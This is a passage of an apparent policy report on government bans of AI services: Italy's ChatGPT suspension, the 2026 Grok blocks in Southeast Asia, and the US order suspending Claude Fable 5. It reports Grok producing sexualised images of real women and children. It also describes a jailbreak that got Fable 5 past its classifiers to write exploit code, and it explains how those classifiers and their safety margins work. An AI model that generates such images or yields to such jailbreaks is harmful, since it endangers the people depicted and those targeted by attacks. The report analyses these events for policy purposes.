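| Period after the ban began | First business days | Four business days | Eight weeks, including four after the ban |
| Effect on output | About −50% for two days | None found overall | −6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Not separated in the main result | Produced more | Lost the most productivity |

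The two later studies contradict each other about beginners. The longer one is better suited to measuring a lasting effect, and beginners may plausibly have worked better at first without a faulty assistant and then missed its help. But a longer period also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect one country and not another. Both studies cover public projects, so they provide little evidence about code that companies keep private. At most, they support an average loss of several per cent among programmers, who were probably among ChatGPT's heaviest users.

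### What investors made of it

The stock market reacted more strongly, according to a working paper by Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting scholar at WashU in St. Louis, and three colleagues. According to the university's summary, shares in Italian firms from the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as professional and technical services, returned 8.7% less during the ban than similar European shares. Small and new Italian firms also did about 7% worse than larger and older ones.

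A loss of 8.7% of a firm's value is too large to be the cost of one month without a chatbot. If a firm is worth fifteen times its yearly profit, that loss equals about sixteen months of profit. The figure is better evidence of what investors feared than of what firms lost. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or expected Italy to restrict other AI services too. Some other event may also have hurt these industries in Italy that month.

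The researchers also found that the ban increased information asymmetry, where some investors know more about a firm than others. They argue that small investors had been using ChatGPT to understand financial information and lost it, while foreign investors kept access. Traders who worry that the other side knows more protect themselves by offering worse prices. This widens the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest a seller will accept, and makes shares more expensive to trade. Spreads did widen during the ban. The loss of information was greatest for firms with few institutional or foreign investors and little analyst coverage, which fits the researchers' explanation. But that explanation requires many Italian investors to have relied on ChatGPT within four months of its launch, which seems doubtful.

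Bertomeu criticizes the Garante for acting without consulting those affected or weighing costs and benefits. The criticism is fair on the economic cost, but an emergency power would be of little use if the authority had to consult first. The Garante could perhaps have published its conditions in March and given OpenAI a few weeks to meet them. OpenAI might then have made the same changes without interrupting the service, since they cost little.

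### VPNs and Tor

Some Italians got around the geoblock, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs jumped in the days after the ban, and that more people used Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by relaying traffic. They had no daily figures for VPN use itself. Searches only show interest, and Tor users are a small and unusual group, so neither measure shows what share of Italian ChatGPT use continued.

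Companies that sell or review VPNs also reported steep rises in demand. Their figures are weaker evidence than the academic ones because the companies profit from such reports and, as in Nepal, gave percentages without a clear baseline.

Evading the ban may have been harder at work than at home, because many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on company devices. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that evasion would make their estimates too small, since some of the Italians they counted as losing ChatGPT still had it. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or a switch to other AI tools could have distorted their results and concluded that neither had much effect.

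Some Italians reached ChatGPT through VPNs, but this leakage hardly affected the outcome. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it treated personal data, and OpenAI cooperated. Leakage matters more when a company refuses to change and the state has to rely on the ban itself to prevent harm.

### Why a ban would cost more now

The losses measured in 2023 occurred when few businesses depended on AI. Istat, Italy's statistics office, found that 5% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2023 and 16.4% in 2025. Eurostat's figure for the whole EU rose from 8% to 20% over the same two years. These surveys count a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that could not operate without it, so they measure dependence only roughly.

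The GitHub studies average the loss over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so the average loss grows as more people use it. If, hypothetically, one in four developers used ChatGPT in early 2023, a 6.4% average loss would mean a loss of about 26% for each user. If three in four used it and each lost the same amount, the average loss would be about 19%.

The way people use these models has also changed. In 2023, most people typed questions into a chat window and could go back to a search engine. Many companies now build hosted models into their own products through an API. The Italian suspension did not stop GitHub Copilot, which used an OpenAI model, but an order that covered the API could stop a bank's customer service or a hospital's transcription software, whose users may never have heard of the developer.

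However, users also have more substitutes now. In April 2023 ChatGPT had few rivals, and Google did not open its chatbot Bard to EU users until that July. A firm that lost one developer's model today could switch to another's, though it would have to test its software again and might need new contracts. A ban on one developer might therefore cost less than the growth in use suggests, while a ban on several at once would cost far more.

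OpenAI would lose much more from an Italian ban now than in 2023, which makes the threat stronger. But a regulator would find it harder to justify shutting off a service that so many firms need, especially over demands as modest as a privacy notice and a few forms.

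## The Grok blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT worked because OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines instead blocked the chatbot Grok at the network level, because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is also built into his social network X, which stayed open in all three countries. Each government lifted its block within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards.

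### The pictures and the first warnings

xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes. People on X could then ask Grok, in a sentence, to alter a photograph of a real person. Many asked it to put women in revealing clothes, and some of the pictures showed children undressed or in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

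xAI had made Grok permissive on purpose. The image generator had a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported. According to Virginia, xAI's standing instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that a person was under age.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards to stop Grok from producing content illegal in Malaysia. X replied on 7 and 9 January. In a statement quoted in The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the commission said that X's replies "relied primarily on user-initiated reporting mechanisms" and did not address the risks in the tool's design. The objection was reasonable, because other people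 have usually seen such a picture by the time anyone can report it.

Indonesia's communications ministry asked X for an explanation on the day it announced its block, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access To Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

### Three blocks and the terms for lifting them

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation on private online services (VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*). The Singapore think tank RSIS (2026) describes this as the first direct state intervention against Grok. Malaysia followed on 11 January, when the MCMC told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app. The commission acted before it had received many complaints, with only 17 reports and complaints about Grok recorded by 22 January (The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*,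 2026). The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January.

The blocks did these governments little political harm. Indonesia and Malaysia both have strict rules against online pornography (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and few people would defend the pictures in public. The loss to users, which a state weighs before carrying out a ban, was also small because they still had X and other chatbots.

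| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Government announced its end | 31 January | 23 January | 21 January |
| What X offered | A letter describing planned measures | Assurances at a meeting on 21 January | An explanation and corrective action |
| Check before access returned | None reported | None reported | Officials said they had checked the safeguards |

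Malaysia had said the block would last until X put effective safeguards in place, particularly against content involving women and children, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). On 13 January it announced legal action against X and xAI, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). After meeting X's representatives, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make explicit images. The commission lifted the block the next day. It relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and promised to keep monitoring the service, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

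An official at the Philippine government's cybercrime centre said the centre had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). He did not describe the check.

Indonesia kept its block the longest. On 26 January the minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary commission that the block was still in place while her ministry waited to be sure that Grok would comply (Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026)), although ContentAsia listed Indonesia among the countries that had restored access by that date. The ministry announced conditional access on 31 January, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). X had promised in a letter to strengthen technical safeguards, limit certain features, tighten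 internal policies and set up procedures for responding to incidents. The official in charge called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*).

The governments' published summaries of X's promises are too vague to check. Nobody can test a limit on "certain features" without knowing which features it covers. Malaysia's statements did not define an effective safeguard. Italy's nine conditions for OpenAI and Brazil's list of accounts for X were much easier to check. X made its most testable promise about Grok to the whole world on 14 January, before any of the three governments restored access.

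### Why the blocks leaked

Some people could get around the blocks with a VPN, because the internet providers used light filtering, far weaker than Russia's newer equipment. The filtering still had some effect. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur who tried Grok on the first day got no response, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

The larger gap was X itself. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS, explains that X has embedded a version of Grok in its platform. A user can therefore reach the model without visiting Grok's website or opening its app. Because the request and the answer travel inside X's encrypted traffic, an internet provider can see that somebody is connected to X, but not whether that person is reading the news or asking Grok for a picture. When Brazil blocked X in 2024, Cloudflare could separate X's traffic from other companies' traffic, but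 only X can separate Grok from the rest of X.

The blocks were weakest on X, where the scandal had begun and the problem was most visible. There is no known estimate of how much Grok use continued in the three countries.

Unless the company agrees to switch off an AI feature locally, a government can either block only the separate app, leaving the feature available on the platform, or block the whole platform. Blocking only the app prevents less harm, while blocking the platform takes much more away from users, since many people would miss X but not Grok. Governments would face the same choice with a model built into a search engine or an office program, where the losses could be much larger.

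### What xAI changed, and when

xAI's public response was dismissive. When Fortune asked about the blocks, the company sent an email that said only "Legacy Media Lies". But by then it had already begun to change the product.

On 8 January xAI said it was restricting image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to a Reuters report in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. AsiaOne presents this limit as a response to the bans and investigations, but it came two days before the first ban. It was also a weak measure. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the limit did not stop the pictures and "simply made that generation profitable".

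X announced a wider restriction on 14 January. It said Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal.

Indonesia's block was four days old by then and Malaysia's was three, so the blocks could have prompted this second change, but so could several other events. Britain's Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on the day of X's announcement. The Philippine block began two days after the announcement and cannot have caused it.

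The meeting in Malaysia and the letter to Indonesia are easier to attribute to the blocks, since X needed both to get Grok restored. It is less clear that the blocks changed Grok, because in both cases X may have been describing measures it had already taken.

### Britain, the EU and the American states

Britain had more to threaten X with than the three Southeast Asian governments did, since Ofcom could fine X a share of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block the whole platform. But officials said in late January that they would have to clear a "high bar" before seeking a block (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*).

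On 3 February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulators' decisions. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok inside X but not the standalone chatbot. The Southeast Asian regulators' blocks, by contrast, worked better on the standalone chatbot than on the version inside X.

Ofcom then announced an audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using its own accounts and devices. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional finding. The investigation did produce one change, though it had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom found that users could see some pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed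 this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

The European Commission opened a case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep an AI feature out of its risk reports by treating it as a separate service.

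An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply in December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. She also notes that the US government has been pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. New Mexico sued the companies and Musk himself on 1 December (Willis, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, 2026). It is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation and the profits the companies made (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). These suits are too recent to have led to a judgment.

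Virginia also calls X's January announcement false or misleading because people could still make the pictures through Grok's standalone app and website. xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It has also brought at least three lawsuits against users.

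### Whether the pictures stopped

Tests after the January changes suggest that X dealt with the most public part of the problem. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok's account on X was no longer producing anything like as many sexualised pictures. But when its reporters gave the separate chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues, it sexualised them in most of the tests, even when told that the person had not consented. This supports Virginia's complaint about the standalone service, the part that Ofcom could not investigate.

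Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED looked again in June and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some looked like photographs and others were plainly artificial. Users had found ways around the new limits, and some of the pictures became unavailable only after WIRED asked the company about them, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). WIRED searched for existing pictures, so its findings don't show how often Grok refused requests or how far the total had fallen since January.

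Around the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal law by failing to build in protections from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

None of these tests is known to have taken place in Malaysia, Indonesia or the Philippines, and X may have set stricter limits there. If it did not, the Malaysian minister was wrong to tell parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok. All three governments had promised to keep monitoring the service, but none is known to have blocked it again.

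### How much the blocks mattered

A ban that people can get around can still work if it embarrasses the company. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, their decisions made news around the world, and the Philippines copied them within a week. Before the blocks, xAI had placed only a weak limit on free users, but the restriction it introduced afterwards covered subscribers too. On this reading, Malaysians' continued access to Grok through X hardly matters, because the company was worried about which country would block Grok next.

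The other reading, which fits the dates better, is that X would have acted even without the blocks. xAI had started to back down before any country blocked Grok, and the January restriction on editing also applied in countries that had not blocked it. X had more to fear from a British fine than from losing a standalone app in three countries for a few weeks. In May SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some over Grok, which suggests it took the complaints seriously.

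Embarrassment may also have been a weaker motive than it seems, because Musk may have welcomed some of the bad publicity. Vergnolle links to a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspect him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

The blocks probably led X to negotiate in Malaysia and Indonesia, and they may have brought the wider restriction forward by some days. Too many governments acted in the same week to tell from the dates whether the blocks sped up the restriction. The American lawsuits might settle this if they force the company to disclose internal staff messages from that time.

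Whichever pressure mattered most, X did more about the pictures Grok posted publicly than about those it made for users in private. A company that mainly wants to end a scandal has reason to do this. Many AI safety rules cover practices that outsiders cannot easily see, such as how a developer tests a model or guards its weights. A short block that users can get around would probably do less to enforce those rules, unless the government could check the company's assurances before restoring access.

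## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest and most capable models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the government more access to its future models.

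The American order came from the developer's home state, relied on export law and applied worldwide, unlike the market bans in Italy and Indonesia, which affected only people in those countries. Users had no way around it because Anthropic had stopped offering Fable 5 everywhere. During Italy's ban, some Italians reached ChatGPT through a VPN because OpenAI still served neighbouring countries.

### From launch to shutdown

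Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. When Anthropic launched them on 9 June, it offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government learned of it almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

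The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. Anthropic did neither, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Both models were offline by ten that evening, while Anthropic's older models stayed available.

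The 90-minute ultimatum was a badly designed threat. The eventual fix took about two weeks, so Anthropic could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the models. The worst immediate consequence of refusing was an order to withdraw them. In the condition for compliance given earlier, the cost of complying was therefore about as large as the loss from the ban, and a company in that position may as well wait to see whether the government is bluffing. Anthropic also disputed that there was anything serious to fix.

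Anthropic may not have known everything the government wanted. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign company with suspected links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut that company off without any such threat. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that such suspicions were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic said the White House never raised them in the talks about the jailbreak.

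Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. But on 19 June President Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

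### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), the law professor who criticised the delays to the TikTok ban, reconstructed the most likely basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover certain kinds of "technology" as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

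Nobody had used these powers to control access to an AI model before. Whether they authorize this depends on what the government was trying to control, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

- The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.
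- The model's answers might also qualify. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. This could cover an answer that explains how to build such a tool, but hardly one that corrects a student's essay.
- Any use of the model by a foreigner is the broadest reading, and the one that Anthropic's account of the order suggests. It is also the most doubtful.

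Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, because they receive only the results and never the software itself. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered such use. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by showing that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. The legal case would therefore depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

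Rozenshtein still found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock thought it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems, and that it might conflict with court decisions protecting published computer code as speech.

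No court is known to have ruled on the order. Anthropic was willing to fight the government in court, as it was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. But a lawsuit over Fable 5 would have taken longer than the talks did, and the company would have risked criminal penalties if it kept the model running in the meantime. Companies followed the administration's wishes more closely than the statute both here, where Anthropic obeyed an order that may not have been valid, and in the TikTok case, where American companies disobeyed a valid law because the president wanted them to.

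### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering if the request looks like a harmful hacking task. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without unlocking anything dangerous, if the request it gets through was blocked only because of the margin.

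According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says it later gave the same tasks to other models, and that its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. It also says every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

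The government's account was far more alarming. Trump adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Administration officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. They also said Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down.

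The main question is whether the same technique would have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report were ordinary, but the comparison alone does not show what else the method could have unlocked. Anthropic says the method unlocked nothing special, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. It adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That would damage the government's case, but this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

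The dispute's outcome also fits Anthropic's version better. The government had reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. It accepted a classifier aimed at one technique, which should not have been enough if the safeguards had failed as broadly as officials claimed. However, one official told Axios on the first day that the models needed to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. By that reasoning, the delay was useful regardless of what Anthropic changed.

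Even if the danger was real, the order could prevent only the harm that Fable 5 made possible and other models did not. Kimi is an open-weight model family, so if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, attackers already had the ability and would keep it whatever Anthropic was ordered to do. The government reportedly also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern was not limited to Anthropic. But the dispute with the Pentagon made the order easy to read as a punishment, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

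### What Anthropic conceded

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to steps that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported on. Anthropic's announcement was more specific.

- It trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.
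- It will give government testers expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. They can also test the safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on such threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and set aside computing power for government testing.

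Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. Such a scale could have made the June demand much clearer, because the government and the company would already have agreed on when to act.

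It is hard to say how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and an executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government their models 30 days before release. The company had let the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and said that officials had explicitly approved the release. The early access and information sharing therefore extended existing arrangements, but the classifier was new, so it is more clearly a result of the order.

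The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are among the model's main uses. The weaker Opus 4.8 then answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh the added false alarms against the safety benefit. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier made the product slightly worse for customers and added very little safety.

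Anthropic had strong reasons to settle anyway. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility from the administration and the risk of the government turning the models off again could both have hindered the share sale. Fear of another order probably mattered more than the sales lost in June, since Fable 5 had been on the market for only a few days and Anthropic was still selling its other models.

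### Whether customers left for Chinese models

Four days after the order, GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to hundreds of competing models. Use of the model grew quickly. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present the release as the market's response to the order. They note that Chinese open-weight models had reached roughly 61% of use among OpenRouter's top models, and argue that cutting off American models leads foreign customers to look elsewhere.

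Most of that 61% is unrelated to Fable 5. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts the Chinese share at about 2% in mid-2025 and attributes the growth largely to developers switching to cheaper models for easier tasks. The share had already passed 60% in May, before Anthropic launched Fable 5, according to PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting.

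*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, collected OpenRouter's traffic by developer for each week of June, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The study concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but its combined figures for the Chinese developers suggest a different conclusion.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
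|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The combined share of the five Chinese developers barely changed over the month, ending slightly lower. GLM's gain of 6.7 points roughly matched the 8.5 points that the other four lost after the second week. The data do not track individual customers, so some may have left Anthropic for GLM while others left DeepSeek for an American model. But there was no general shift to Chinese models in the two weeks after the order.

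The weekly table also slightly exaggerates GLM's rise because it appears to count only the new version. It puts GLM at zero in early June, but the study's daily figures show an older version, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day, which would have been between 1% and 2% of the total.

The daily figures are the best evidence about the cause. GLM's traffic was below normal from 13 to 15 June, at 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, when it should have risen if developers were rushing to replace Fable 5. The first two days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day, when it released the weights, before settling at about 330 billion. (Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to 13 June, but OpenRouter recorded no GLM-5.2 traffic until the 16th.) The investor Tomasz Tunguz has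 found that the use of open models on OpenRouter surges with each launch as developers try the new model, so a similar surge would probably have followed GLM-5.2 in any month.

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 3.1 points between the week of Fable 5's launch and the end of June, which erased the 1.6 points it had gained in launch week and left it 1.5 points below its share before the launch. The order probably explains at least part of that fall. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 5% over the same period, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, but it was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch because OpenRouter as a whole was growing fast. Most users evidently fell back on Anthropic's other models or had never switched to Fable 5.

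OpenRouter is only one part of the market. Its customers are developers who can change models easily and care a lot about price, so they should react to a shutdown faster than a bank with a yearly contract. That makes the absence of a large shift more telling. But a bank that began looking for a second supplier in June would not show up in these figures, and the effect on such decisions could take years to appear. Z.ai did use the order in its marketing and promised access without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

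Even a small move to GLM-5.2 could matter for safety, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Some security firms were already using it to find vulnerabilities. In one test by the security company Semgrep, it did better at finding them than Anthropic's coding tool.

### What allied governments said

The order was not aimed at allied governments, but their citizens lost the models too. Two days later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that anyone who relied too heavily on certain models could be cut off and that it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology at the European Commission, called the cut-off another wake-up call for Europe. In the European Parliament, even Aura Salla, a former Meta executive, said that Europe could not build on technology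 that a foreign government could switch off overnight, as the think tank CEPA reported.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode to the fallout from Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which broke while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, which alarmed people abroad. Foreign customers began looking for suppliers outside the United States, and in Kerry's view the distrust never went away, even after the government reformed its surveillance practices. He expects the export order to have a similar effect.

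The comparison is useful but may overstate what one 18-day shutdown could do. The EU had announced at the start of June, before the order, that it planned to depend less on foreign technology, and Kerry himself counts some 46 countries already spending public money on their own AI projects. The order strengthened the case for those plans but did not give anyone a model as good as Fable 5. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate, although he expected Chinese models to be an attractive back-up for some purposes.

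At the G7 summit in France that week, Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the best American models. This might calm some allies, but CEPA points out that it would also make access a favour that Washington could withdraw. The offer also conflicted with the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind that programme no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

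A home state's power to shut off a model is therefore strong at first but may weaken with use. Each order gives foreign customers another reason to keep an alternative ready. Once they have one, the next order will hurt them less and the developer more.

### Proposals for a lawful power to block models

On 10 June, two days before the US government blocked Claude Fable 5, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models. It published a framework for regulation, introduced in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Amodei made the case in an essay. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

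The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Quartz (2026) lists the four dangers it targets: AI that helps people make biological weapons, helps them hack critical infrastructure, escapes human control, or speeds up AI research. Companies would have to let independent testers examine their models. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

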